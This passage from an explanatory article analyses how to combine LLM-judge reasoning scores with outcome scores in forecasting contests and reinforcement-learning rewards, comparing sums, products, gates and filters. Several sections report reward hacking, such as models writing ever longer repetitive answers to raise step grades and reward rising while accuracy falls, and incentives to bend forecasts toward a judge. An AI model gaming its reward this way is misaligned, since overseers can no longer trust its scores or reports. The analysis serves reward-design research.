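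Forecasters may also gain from exaggerating. The formula assumes that the judge's bonus follows the Brier score, which keeps honest reporting the best policy, but a judge is more likely to react to the distance between the forecast and the result. If the bonus is c times (1 − that distance), with w = 0.5 and c = 0.4, a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% does best by reporting 78%.

An organiser who knew c could compensate by raising w, the weight on the judges' scores. Merit and result count equally when w = 1/(2 − c), which is 0.625 for c = 0.4. But raising w also gives more weight to the judges' other biases, including their preference for long answers.

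### Results built into machine grades

A process reward model can be influenced by outcomes during its own training. It learns from solutions in which every step has a label, and expert labels are expensive. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish labels for correctness, which is whether a step is valid in itself, from labels for value, which is how much the step is expected to contribute to a right final answer. Some early automated methods just gave the intermediate steps the label of the final outcome.

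Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method now mostly of historical interest, estimated the value of each step by having a model continue from it several times and checking the final answers. If six of eight continuations are right, the step's value is 0.75. This estimate is less noisy than a single result, but it does not measure whether the step is sound. A false step gets a high value if the model usually corrects it later or remembers the answer and produces it regardless, while a valid step on a very hard problem gets a low value because most continuations fail. A reward that adds such grades to a score for the final answer therefore combines two measures of accuracy. Hiding the answer from the grader during use does not help, because the labels it learned from were based on final answers.

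LLM judges can learn the result more directly. Liu and colleagues list the reference answer as an optional input to a reward model, and a judge that has it can check the final line against it and skim the argument. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) includes this failure among known judge biases and calls it "fallacy oversight", which means ignoring errors in the steps and looking only at whether the final result is correct.

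*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example of how a verdict in the prompt can override what a judge sees. Two LLM judges with access to the computer system checked the same database transfer, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also been given a false verdict from a supposed expert who had screened the work. That judge failed the work with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99. This is a single case, and it is only an analogy for grading with a reference answer, because the judge received a false verdict rather than a true answer.

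### Learning to explain what happened

Xu and colleagues warn of a related problem in training, where rewarding a forecasting model on a single realised outcome can induce reasoning that rationalises that outcome. They describe this only as a possibility and cite no experiment for it.

A judge who knows the result might reinforce overconfident reasoning. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance of a strike, and the strike happens. The sampled rationales that argued most confidently for a strike get the best Brier scores, so training makes their arguments more likely, including the bad ones. Over many similar questions, the strikes that never happened would penalize such confidence, which is why a proper scoring rule works on average. But a training set is finite, and a model can learn a separate explanation for each question in it. A judge who knows about the strike makes this worse, because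 the confident explanation now looks like good reasoning too.

Xu and colleagues mention two partial remedies. The first compares the forecast with how often the event happened in similar situations. If 6 of 20 similar disputes led to strikes, the target becomes 0.3 instead of 1. With only 20 cases, though, that rate has a standard error of about 0.10, and someone must decide which disputes are similar. The second is gradient masking, which prevents the reward from changing some parts of what the model writes.

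### When a result is fair evidence

Results are sometimes a good guide to the quality of reasoning. Baron and Hershey designed their cases so that the judge knew everything the decision-maker knew, and they accept that this is rare outside the laboratory. A judge can learn something from a result when they cannot see what the agent knew, especially when the agent has a motive to mislead them about it. Several results from similar decisions can also show that the agent's probabilities were wrong.

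How much a judge can infer from the result depends on the task. In mathematics, a wrong answer means the solution contains an error (unless the answer key is wrong), so telling the judge can help it find the error. A right answer is much weaker evidence of sound reasoning, because flawed solutions can also reach it, as the earlier examples show. In forecasting, a single result is weak evidence either way. Suppose sound reasoning puts a forecast on the right side of 50% in 75% of cases, and poor reasoning does so in 60%. A judge that starts at 50% confidence that the reasoning was sound should move to 56% after one success or 38% after one failure. After 15 successes in 20 forecasts, it should still be only 73% confident.

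In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) checked 150 runs by AI forecasting agents on 30 prediction-market questions for reasoning errors. Runs with errors predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without them. Thirty questions are too few to rule out a modest difference, but the finding fits the calculation.

Even when a result is informative, a blended reward already includes it through the outcome score. A judge who counts it again in the reasoning score changes the weights without telling anyone. If the organisers think results deserve more influence, they can lower w openly.

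### Keeping the result out of the grade

Asking judges to ignore the result is easy but probably not enough, since people who already believed they should ignore it were still influenced by it. Having judges think about the decision-maker's reasons first may help more. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and others in which drawing attention to people's intentions before the evaluation reduced outcome bias.

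The most reliable remedy is to grade rationales before anyone knows the result. This suits forecasting, where the rationale always comes first. Organisers can collect and lock the grades before the event, but they must then pay to grade every rationale promptly, including those for questions they later cancel. Early grading also does not stop judges from favouring rationales that agree with their own forecasts.

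Chai and colleagues trained a forecasting model entirely on blind grades. An LLM judge scored each stage of the research on search, evidence, inference, probability and record-keeping, using only what was available at that point. A stage that contained an invented fact or leaked the outcome scored −1. Training improved the Brier score of the better of two versions from 0.192 to 0.151 on one set of 229 questions and from 0.162 to 0.147 on another set of 126. The reward had no outcome score, so the study did not test a blend. It shows that blind grades can improve accuracy, but measuring the effect of blinding would require training a second model with the same rubric and a judge who knew the results.

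For problems that already have answers, organisers can hide the answer key from the judge, but a weak judge may need it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that a model that cannot tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to grade the reasoning reliably. A sensible approach is to have the judge solve a sample of the problems first, and to withhold the key only if the judge does well.

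Judges still need to see the agent's forecast to check that the rationale supports it, and showing it does little harm once the result is hidden.

Using separate judges for reasoning and results helps only if those grading the reasoning do not know the results. A judge who has seen the leaderboard knows a good deal about them. Separate panels do let organisers measure the leak. If they tell a random half of the judges the result and give both halves the same rationales, they can estimate c by comparing how much higher each half grades successes than failures. They can then subtract c·S from the informed grades, but this corrects only the average leak, and some judges will be more biased than others.

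Organisers can still use results to decide which rationales to recheck. After a surprising failure, a judge might discover that the forecaster misread the question or invented a source, and can lower the locked grade for a fault that was already visible in the text. But if judges recheck only failures, equally careless forecasters who were lucky keep their grades, and grades again depend partly on the result. To prevent this, organisers would need to recheck successes at the same rate.

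## Rules for combining the two scores

The weighted average used so far is only one way to combine a judged score with an outcome score. The choice of rule matters most when the two scores disagree. A lucky guess has a right answer and poor reasoning, while an honest near miss has good reasoning and a wrong answer. Suppose the outcome score S is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the judged score J is 0.9 for good reasoning and 0.2 for poor reasoning. Five rules then pay as follows:

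| Rule | Right, good reasoning | Right, poor reasoning | Wrong, good reasoning | Wrong, poor reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum: ½J + ½S | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Product: J × S | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate: S × (½ + ½J) | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter: S, for selected answers only | 1 | left out | left out | 0 |
| Separate rewards: S and J | 1 and 0.9 | 1 and 0.2 | 0 and 0.9 | 0 and 0.2 |

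A gate rewards reasoning only when the answer is correct. A filter uses the judged reasoning score to choose which answers a model trains on, but rewards those answers only for correctness.

People in a contest respond to the payments themselves. Under the common training method described earlier, known as GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a language model learns instead from each answer's advantage, which is its reward after normalising within the group. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. If a model samples one answer of each kind, the advantages are:

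| Rule | Right, good reasoning | Right, poor reasoning | Wrong, good reasoning | Wrong, poor reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome score only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Weighted sum | +1.39 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −1.39 |
| Product | +1.69 | −0.20 | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| Gate | +1.38 | +0.52 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| Filter | +1.00 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |

In this group, the product discourages the lucky guess, the gate reinforces it, and the filter excludes it from training. The gate also penalizes the well-reasoned near miss nearly as much as a reward for correctness alone does.

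These figures depend on the other answers in the group. Suppose a lucky guess is the only right answer among four. Under a product or a gate, its advantage is 1.73 whether the judge gives it 0.2 or 0.9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. So neither rule lowers the advantage of a lone lucky guess. Lone right answers are most common on hard questions.

### Weighted sums

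A weighted sum gives some credit to a well-reasoned answer that is nearly right. It also lets a model learn from questions that it always gets wrong. If every answer sampled for a question is wrong, a product or a gate gives them all 0 and the model learns nothing from that group, whereas a sum still ranks them by their reasoning. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a reward for correctness alone would have given a training signal in 28% of groups for Molmo 2 and 39% for Gemma 4. A rubric that also graded the physical principle, the units and the reasoning gave one in 89% and 95%.

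But the extra signal did not make the models more accurate. In one run, the average grade rose from 0.80 to 0.90 for the principle, from 0.70 to 0.86 for units, and from 0.38 to 0.50 for reasoning, while correctness stayed near 0.06 out of 1.

The weakness of adding the two scores is that a high one can make up for a low one. In the first table, better-looking reasoning raises the reward for a wrong answer from 0.10 to 0.45. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same problem within a rubric, where a response can miss the one critical requirement and recover the marks by meeting easier ones. One alternative is to group the criteria and award a group's marks only if the response meets every criterion in that group.

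*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a training run that added rewards for good behaviour to a reward for correct answers. By step 1302 the total reward was still rising but accuracy was falling, which only a test on held-out questions revealed. The guide argues that reweighting the rewards would merely have moved the problem, since the model could still collect the behaviour rewards without answering correctly.

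### Products

Under a product, an answer must do well on both scores to earn much. Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, used one to train a model that answers questions about images. Their reward is

R = 0.9 × (D × J × S) + 0.1 × F

S is 1 if the answer is right. D is 1 if the model correctly decided whether the question needed step-by-step reasoning. F is 1 if the response has the required format. J is the average of three yes-or-no checks by an LLM judge: whether the logic holds, whether the facts match the image and the question, and whether the answer follows from the reasoning. If D and F are both 1, the rewards for the four cases are 0.91, 0.28, 0.10 and 0.10. A right answer that fails all three checks gets 0.10, the same as a wrong answer.

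Multiplying the scores makes the reward very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly gives 0 to a sound but unusual solution, the model learns to avoid it as if it were wrong. Shu and colleagues also tried letting the judge choose any value between 0 and 1 instead of answering yes or no. Accuracy on LogicVista, a test of visual logic, fell from 63.8% to 59.4%, below the 61.4% they got by rewarding answers alone. They suspect that a judge cannot reliably tell reasoning worth 0.7 from reasoning worth 0.8, so the finer scale mostly adds noise.

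*PRIME* (2026) also had success with a strict yes-or-no rule, which gave a reward only when the answer was right and the judge found the process consistent. Compared with rewarding answers alone, this raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter model. In the mathematics experiments of *PAPO* (2026), however, simply multiplying the two scores gave only small and inconsistent gains over rewarding correctness, according to the survey of reward models by Liu and colleagues. The studies used different tasks and judges, so it is not clear why the results differ.

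A milder product rule keeps any single fault from reducing the reward to zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) multiplies a score for useful steps by a factor for each of four kinds of bad step. Each factor is 1 − λr, where r is the share of steps with that fault and λ is below 1. With λ = 0.5, a solution in which half the steps are redundant keeps 75% of its score. The method also multiplies by a brevity factor, so a short answer with no useful steps earns nothing. If brevity were an added bonus instead, the model could earn it by cutting useful steps.

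Multiplying the two scores also requires that neither be negative. Some training programs score a wrong answer as −1, and multiplying that by J would give −0.9 for good reasoning and −0.2 for poor reasoning, so the model would learn to reason badly whenever it expected to be wrong.

### Gates

When S can only be 1 or 0, a product is a special case of a gate. The general formula is

R = S × (a + (1 − a) × J)

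where a is the base payment for a right answer. Setting a to 0 gives the product, and a larger a makes the judge's opinion matter less.

In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a gate to train models that write programs. They first published the method as Posterior-GRPO and now call it Consistency-Gated GRPO. A program receives 1 point for the right format and 1 for passing every test. It also receives a reasoning score between 0 and 1, but only if it passes. The rewards for the four cases are therefore 2.9, 2.2, 1 and 1, which have the same effect in training as the gate in the tables.

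The reasoning score comes from a separate model, the grader. To train it, Fan and colleagues had a language model write an explanation, then improve it or insert flaws such as a false fact or a missing step, and they taught the grader to prefer the better version. On a benchmark of 219 pairs of sound and flawed reasoning, the grader chose the sound one 62.6% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Even with this weak grader, the gated reward raised average accuracy to 58.5% on coding benchmarks and 51.5% on mathematics, compared with 54.9% and 48.0% for a reward without the reasoning score.

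They also compared the strict gate with two other rules on the same coding task over the first 500 training steps. One multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, and the other added the score every time. Both did worse than the gate, and addition did worst. With addition, the average reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while the model's coding stopped improving. The score rose slowly with the gate, and coding improved along with it.

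Giving right answers a larger base reward limits the damage that a bad judge can do. *H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) gives 0 for a wrong answer and 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4) for a right one, where p is a judge's grade from 1 to 5. A right answer therefore receives between 0.7 and 1, and grades of 4 and 5 receive the same reward. *StructReward* (2026) uses a smaller base, giving 0.25 for a right answer and roughly another 0.75 for steps that match a reference solution. With a base this small, the rule is close to multiplying the two scores.

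*EnGRICH* (2026) proves that under its gated reward every correct response receives more than every incorrect one, however good the incorrect one's reasoning looks. It also warns that this holds only for single responses, and that maximising the average reward is not the same as maximising accuracy. For example, under the gate in the tables, a model that is right 70% of the time with poor reasoning averages a reward of 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.42. If it changes its style so that the judge gives 0.9 but its accuracy falls to 60%, its average rises to 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, so training would favour the less accurate style. Under Tu and colleagues' formula, the best possible grades could compensate for losing at most 30% of the right answers, because the lowest reward for a right answer is 70% of the highest.

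A gate is also only as reliable as its check for correctness. Fan and colleagues used a strict check, running the programs. Most of Tu and colleagues' problems required a proof, so an LLM judge with a reference solution decided whether the answer was correct. A persuasive but invalid proof could therefore receive both parts of the reward.

Gates give a wrong answer with nearly correct reasoning the same reward as nonsense. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a compromise, in which each wrong answer gets a bonus equal to its reasoning score minus the average score for wrong answers in the same group. In the four cases, that average is 0.55, so the two wrong answers get bonuses of +0.35 and −0.35. The one with better reasoning still earns a higher reward, but the bonuses for wrong answers sum to zero.

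Gates are a poor fit for forecasting because a forecast can miss through bad luck alone. Suppose the organisers count the grade only if the forecast was on the right side of 50%. With the earlier forecast of 0.7 and a grade of 0.8 weighted at 0.3, the forecaster earns 0.877 if the event happens and 0.357 if it does not. This gap of 0.52 is all luck, and it is larger than the gap of 0.28 under a weighted sum or 0.40 under accuracy alone.

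A stricter gate also rewards exaggeration. If the grade counts only for forecasts within 0.2 of the outcome, someone who honestly reports 0.7 can never earn it, so their expected reward is just the accuracy term, 0.7 × 0.79 = 0.55. Reporting 0.8 barely lowers the accuracy score and earns the grade 70% of the time, which raises the expected reward to 0.71. Multiplying J by 1 − Brier avoids this problem if the grade doesn't depend on the forecast, because multiplying a proper scoring rule by a constant leaves the best report unchanged.

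### Filters

Ye and colleagues proposed the process consistency filter (PROF). The model samples more answers than training will use, and a program separates the right ones from the wrong ones. A process reward model grades the steps of each answer. The program then keeps the right answers with the highest average grades and the wrong answers with the lowest, in numbers as equal as possible. For example, if five of eight answers were right and there was room for four, it would keep two right and two wrong. Training then uses only correctness as the reward.

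The filter therefore leaves out both lucky guesses and near misses. Leaving out a near miss does less harm than gating it, because the model does not learn to avoid the sound steps in it. Ye and colleagues also tested a version that selects wrong answers at random, which they suggest using when the grader is unreliable.

The judged score still affects training, because a correct answer that scores below the cutoff is never reinforced. Over time the model will drift towards whatever the grader scores highly. But once an answer is above the cutoff, a higher grade adds nothing to its reward, so padding helps less.

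The grader does not need to be very good. In one test, the filter discarded the lower-graded half of a model's correct answers and removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning, whereas discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. After training, Claude found flaws in 6% of the filtered model's correct test answers, compared with 8% for a model trained on correctness alone. The filter uses more computing because the program samples and grades answers that it then discards. When Ye and colleagues gave ordinary training the same estimated amount of computing, the filtered model still scored almost 2 points higher.

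### Separate rewards

Organisers can also keep the scores separate by running two competitions with their own prize pools, as the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, does. A poor forecaster then cannot top the accuracy table by writing a good essay, and nobody has to decide how many points of accuracy a good explanation is worth. Lucky guessers can still win the accuracy prize but not the reasoning prize, which remains open to forecasters who reasoned well and narrowly missed.

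With separate prizes for accuracy and reasoning, participants still have to decide how to divide their limited time. Suppose an extra hour spent on accuracy raises someone's chance of winning a $1,000 accuracy prize by 1 percentage point, while an hour spent on the explanation raises their chance of winning a $500 reasoning prize by 4 points. The hour is then worth $10 on accuracy and $20 on the explanation, even though the accuracy prize is twice as large. Separate prizes also give nothing to someone who comes second in both.

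Training a single language model on separate rewards is harder because every update changes the same network. The two signals eventually have to be combined, even if only at the last step.

### The rules compared on the same tasks

A few studies ran controlled comparisons by training the same model under different rules. The table gives accuracy in percent. The PROF results are for the version that grades only correct answers.

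| Study and test | Outcome only | Weighted sum | Other rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues, MathVision | 47.3 | 46.1 | 49.4 (product) |
| Shu and colleagues, LogicVista | 61.4 | 60.7 | 63.8 (product) |
| Ye and colleagues, Qwen 1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 (filter) |
| Ye and colleagues, Qwen 7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 (filter) |
| Ye and colleagues, Llama 3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 (filter) |
| Tu and colleagues, HiMath | – | 39.1 | 45.7 (gate) |

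In every comparison that included a model trained on outcomes alone, training on the weighted sum gave worse results. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the sum led the model to write ever longer answers with repetitive steps, which raised the average grade per step. Performance dropped most for Llama, probably because the grader was trained on output from Qwen models and was less reliable on Llama's.

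The comparisons do not prove that every weighted sum is bad. Shu and colleagues based only a third of the reward on the answer, and the rest on the reasoning and the decision to reason. Ye and colleagues multiplied the average step grade by 0.8, a weight taken from an earlier paper, and added it to the outcome score. Giving the judge's scores less weight might have worked better. The models were also small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

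Tu and colleagues' result is weaker than it looks because the test set is small. They trained on 105 of their 151 problems, which left 46 for testing, so the two percentages correspond to 18 and 21 right answers. With a softer gate, the result was 19 right answers, or 41.3%. Their more useful finding is that without a gate, 34% of wrong answers scored at least 3 out of 5 for reasoning.

The other version of PROF, which also grades wrong answers, reached 51.7% on the larger Qwen model but only 22.7% on Llama, below the result from training on outcomes alone. A filter can also do harm if its grader does not suit the model.

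### Effective weight

The weights in a formula do not show how much each score affects the result. Suppose a contest marks both reasoning and accuracy out of 100 and gives each a weight of 0.5. The judges give nearly everyone between 65 and 85, with a standard deviation of 5, while the accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 20. If the two scores are independent, the variance of the totals is

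(0.5 × 5)² + (0.5 × 20)² = 6.25 + 100 = 106.25

A participant who is one standard deviation above average on both scores gains 2.5 points for reasoning and 10 points for accuracy. The judged score therefore accounts for only about 6% of the variance between participants (2.5² / (2.5² + 10²) = 6.25/106.25), although its stated weight is 50%.

To give the scores equal influence, organisers could set the judge's weight to 0.8, since 0.8 × 5 = 0.2 × 20, or divide each score by its own standard deviation before applying the weights. Both methods also enlarge the judges' random errors. In the test of the intelligence rubric described earlier, a single rater's grades had a reliability of 0.37, so about 63% of their variation did not reflect differences between the reports. If such grades supplied half the variance in a contest's totals, about 31% of the total variance would come from the rater.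 Organisers should make the grades more reliable before giving them more influence.

If good reasoners also tend to be accurate, the two scores are correlated, and there is no single correct way to divide the variance of the totals between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the totals in the example rises to 131.25, of which 25 comes from the overlap. Splitting the overlap evenly would attribute 14% of the variance to the judged score.

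The physics rubric mentioned above shows the same effect in reinforcement learning. It scored both correctness and reasoning from 0 to 2, but correctness accounted for 52% of the within-group reward variance for Molmo 2 and 63% for Gemma 4, while reasoning accounted for only 16% and 15%.

The judge's effective weight also changes from one question to the next. If every sampled answer to an easy question is right, the outcome scores are identical, so all the differences in reward come from the judge, however small its stated weight. With a weight of 0.01, two right answers that the judge grades 0.9 and 0.2 get rewards of 0.999 and 0.992. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this gap into advantages of +1 and −1. Fan and colleagues say a benefit of their gate is that a model can keep learning from questions it has mastered, but the model learns only the judge's preferences from those questions.

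### Normalising each reward first

Adding the scores before normalising can erase important differences. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two rewards that are each 0 or 1 and a group of two answers. The answers' totals might be 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. After normalising, all three pairs give the same advantages.

A blended reward might give one point for a correct answer and one for reasoning the judge prefers. If one of two answers is right and well reasoned and the other is neither, they score 2 and 0. If both are wrong but the judge prefers one, they score 1 and 0. If training normalizes rewards within each pair, it would push the model towards the preferred wrong answer as strongly as towards the right one.

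*GDPO* normalises each reward within the group before adding them, then rescales the total across the whole training batch. An answer that wins on both rewards now gets twice the advantage of one that wins on a single reward. Any weights are applied after each reward is normalised, so a reward with a wide spread no longer dominates just because of its scale.

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested the fix on rewards for correct answers combined with rewards for format or length, so the evidence for judged reasoning is indirect. In a small model trained to use software tools, the fix raised average accuracy over five runs from 30.2% with ordinary GRPO to 32.8%, and the share of responses in the right format from 76.3% to 80.7%. For a small mathematics model that had to keep its answers short, accuracy on a competition test was 29.4% with the fix, 23.1% with GRPO and 29.8% before training. Larger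 models gained less, and on some tests GRPO was slightly better. When the researchers instead only left out the division by the standard deviation, the tool-using model never learned the format.

*PAPO* combines separate normalisation with a gate. It normalises correctness across the whole group and the judge's grades among right answers only, then adds the two. In the four cases, the advantages are +2, 0, −1 and −1, so training neither encourages nor discourages the lucky guess. But normalising exaggerates small differences. If the judge had given the two right answers 0.81 and 0.80, their advantages would still be +2 and 0, even though a gap that small is probably noise.

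Normalising does not prevent training from favouring whichever reward is easier to earn. In the mathematics experiments, both methods reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, and accuracy fell at first. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 made little difference to how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With *GDPO*, it raised that model's accuracy on the competition test from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

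## How the weight changes the best strategy

The weight w determines both how well a blended reward measures skill and what an agent gains by changing its forecast or its use of time, so a weight that improves measurement can still encourage worse forecasts. The calculations below use the weighted sum R = w·J + (1 − w)·S, with J and S scaled so that the stated weight equals the effective weight. They assume an agent that knows what the judge likes and wants the highest expected reward. Real forecasters know less and also care about being right, so the calculations measure the incentive and may overstate how much people respond to it.

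### Forecasts that lean towards the judge

As before, S is 1 minus the Brier score, so a forecaster who believes q and reports p loses (p − q)² in expected accuracy. Now suppose the judge's grade rises by b for each unit of p. This could happen if the judge expects the event and finds arguments for it more convincing. The part of the expected reward that depends on p is

w·b·p − (1 − w)·(p − q)²

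Setting the derivative to zero gives the best report:

p = q + w·b / (2(1 − w))

Suppose the forecaster believes 70% and b is 0.2, so raising the forecast by 10 percentage points adds 0.02 to the grade.

| Weight on the judge | Best report | Expected loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.0001 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.054 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.090 |

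The distortion depends on w/(1 − w), so it grows much faster than w. The Good Judgment Project's experiment used equal weights. At those weights the loss is 0.010, equal to the better forecaster's whole advantage in the earlier coin-toss example.

Some exaggeration increases the reward at any weight above zero. The accuracy penalty is the square of the shift, so a shift of 1 percentage point adds a penalty of only 0.0001, while the gain in the grade is proportional to the shift. Reducing the prize does not remove the incentive to exaggerate, because it shrinks the gain and the penalty by the same proportion.

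Suppose the judge has a private forecast m and lowers the grade for a report p by (p − m)². The forecaster's best report is then a weighted average of their own belief q and the judge's forecast, (1 − w)·q + w·m. With w = 0.5, someone who believes 70% and faces a judge who believes 40% should report 55%. If many forecasters do this, the average of their forecasts will partly reflect the judge's opinion.

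If the grade cannot depend on p, then b is 0 and the honest report is best at every weight below 1. One solution is to show the judge the number but grade only whether the rationale supports it. Someone who believes 70% can then earn full marks with a good case for 70%, and gains nothing by claiming 80%. Hiding the number from the judge works less well, because the prose usually reveals which way the forecast leans and the judge can no longer check whether the rationale supports the number.

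A proof about training language models makes this condition more precise. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for news and forecast events. Their reward is the negative Brier score plus a format reward, which is zero if the output passes every check and negative otherwise. The checks cover things like the answer's layout and the names of the tools the model calls. Suppose at least one of the best possible forecasting policies passes every check. No other policy can get a higher reward, because none can forecast better or have a format reward above zero. The best policy under the combined reward is therefore also a best forecaster, however heavily the format reward is weighted.

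The same argument applies to a judged score if an honest forecaster can get the maximum grade at any probability without losing accuracy. A checklist that asks for a base rate and one opposing argument could meet that condition, but the condition fails if the grade keeps rising with confidence or if only forecasts above 80% can get full marks. Ye, Zhang and colleagues also note that their proof covers only the best policy. The format reward can still affect how the policy changes during training, so the total reward can rise without the forecasts improving.

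Their paper identifies another source of distortion, which arises even without a judge. When the group is large, GRPO's division by the standard deviation pulls the model towards a false target, which weights each outcome by its probability divided by the spread of the scores that the sampled forecasts would get if that outcome occurred. Suppose the evidence supports 70% and the sampled forecasts vary slightly around 0.70. Their scores vary about 2.3 times as much if the event fails as if it happens, because the slope of the squared error at a forecast p is 2p if it fails and 2(1 − p) if it happens. Dividing by these spreads moves the target from 0.70 to about 0.84. The target rises further as the model moves towards 0.84.

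In their experiments, the division made probability forecasts worse but barely changed how often the model's top outcome was right. Subtracting the group's average reward without dividing fixes this. Trained this way, their strongest model improved its Brier score on one benchmark from 0.731 to 0.626 (on the 0-to-2 scale).

### Hours spent on the write-up

Forecasters who report honestly still have to divide their time between working out the probability and polishing the explanation. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard model of this choice. In it, an agent divides effort among several tasks, and the employer pays a base wage plus a rate for each thing it can measure. When tasks compete for the same hours, a higher rate for one leads the agent to put less effort into the others.

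Their main example is paying teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters of the idea expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In the model, suppose tests measure basic skills perfectly but nothing measures higher-order thinking. The best rate of pay for test results is then

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

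B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking. C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of effort on thinking rises as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is how fast the marginal cost of effort on one task rises with effort on the other. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the best rate is 0.5, which is half of B₁. If the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, so that C₁₂ is minus half of C₂₂, the best rate is 1.5.

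In some cases the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor whose customer can measure whether the job finishes on time but not how much care goes into the details. If the job is worthless without care, a fixed fee works better than any bonus for punctuality. This assumes the contractor will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and is willing to divide that work as the customer asks. Forecasters who take part out of interest may fit this description better than those who compete for money.

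In a blended reward, the judge measures the write-up and the outcome measures accuracy, so w sets the relative rates. Suppose a forecaster has ten hours, and each score is proportional to the square root of the hours spent on it. Quadrupling the hours then doubles the score. With equal productivity in both tasks, the best number of hours to spend on the write-up is

10 · w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

| Weight on the judge | Hours on the write-up | Hours on the forecast | Accuracy score lost |
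|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 29% |
| 0.7 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 61% |

The last column compares the accuracy score with the score that ten hours of forecasting would have produced. A small weight lowers the accuracy score only slightly, because the last hour of research adds less than the first hour of writing.

These results are sensitive to the assumptions. If an hour of writing raises the grade twice as much as an hour of research raises accuracy, the forecaster spends 4.2 hours on the write-up at w = 0.3 instead of 1.6. If returns do not diminish, the forecaster spends every hour on research below w = 0.5 and every hour on writing above it.

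Writing can also improve a forecast, since explaining a number may expose a mistake in it, but this does not always protect accuracy. Suppose an hour of writing improves accuracy half as much as an hour of research. At w = 0.3, the forecaster now writes for 5.4 hours, because writing raises both scores. The loss of accuracy rises from 8% to 14% because the forecaster spends much more time writing, and each extra hour adds less to accuracy than the hour of research it replaces.

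Holmstrom and Milgrom's model favours giving the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the rest to another, with stronger incentives for the first. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (2020), a forum post, makes a similar proposal for tournaments. Some participants would gather information, and others would make forecasts and vote for whatever information helped them. The forecasters would then have no reason to withhold votes, because they would not be competing with the people they voted for. The drawback is that the person who writes the explanation would no longer have to commit to a number.

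### How much the judge adds to measurement

Organisers who want to identify skill have a good reason to raise w. Suppose the judged score and the average outcome score both measure the same skill without bias, and their errors are independent. The judge's error has variance u. A single question has an outcome error with variance v, so the average over n questions has variance v/n. The variance of the blended error is

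w²·u + (1 − w)²·v/n

It is smallest when

w = (v/n) / (v/n + u)

With v = 1 and u = 0.1, the judge's grade carries as much information as v/u = 10 questions. The best weight on the grade is therefore 91% for one question, 50% for ten and 7% (10/147) for 137. Adding the grade at the best weight cuts the error variance by half with ten questions but by only 7% with 137.

The formula treats u as fixed, which makes sense if the judge grades a forecaster's work as a whole or always overrates the same style. If the judge grades every rationale separately and makes an independent error each time, those errors also average out, and the best weight doesn't depend on the number of questions.

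Scoring on outcomes alone can rank a large field of forecasters badly. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 contestants forecasting 100 events with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. The contestants' errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points, each too high or too low at random. The most likely winner ranked around 100th in true accuracy, and the very best forecasters never won.

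Pairwise comparisons looked much more sensible. A contestant whose typical error was 5 points smaller than another's had about a 75% chance of getting the better score. The trouble arises in a large field, where the best contestants all report nearly the same probabilities and so get nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants err in different directions, and a few happen to err towards what actually occurred, which can give them better scores than the best contestants.

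Aldous illustrates this with 100 events that each have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster's squared errors add up to exactly 25. Someone who randomly reports 40% or 60% has an expected total of 26, but beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. With 300 contestants of varying accuracy, the winning total is likely to be around 23.

The paradox depends on having some nearly perfect forecasters. When Aldous raised the smallest typical error to as much as 15 points, better forecasters did win more often than worse ones, though the winner was still often outside the top few. The model also assumes contestants make independent errors. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, which leaves fewer lucky outliers.

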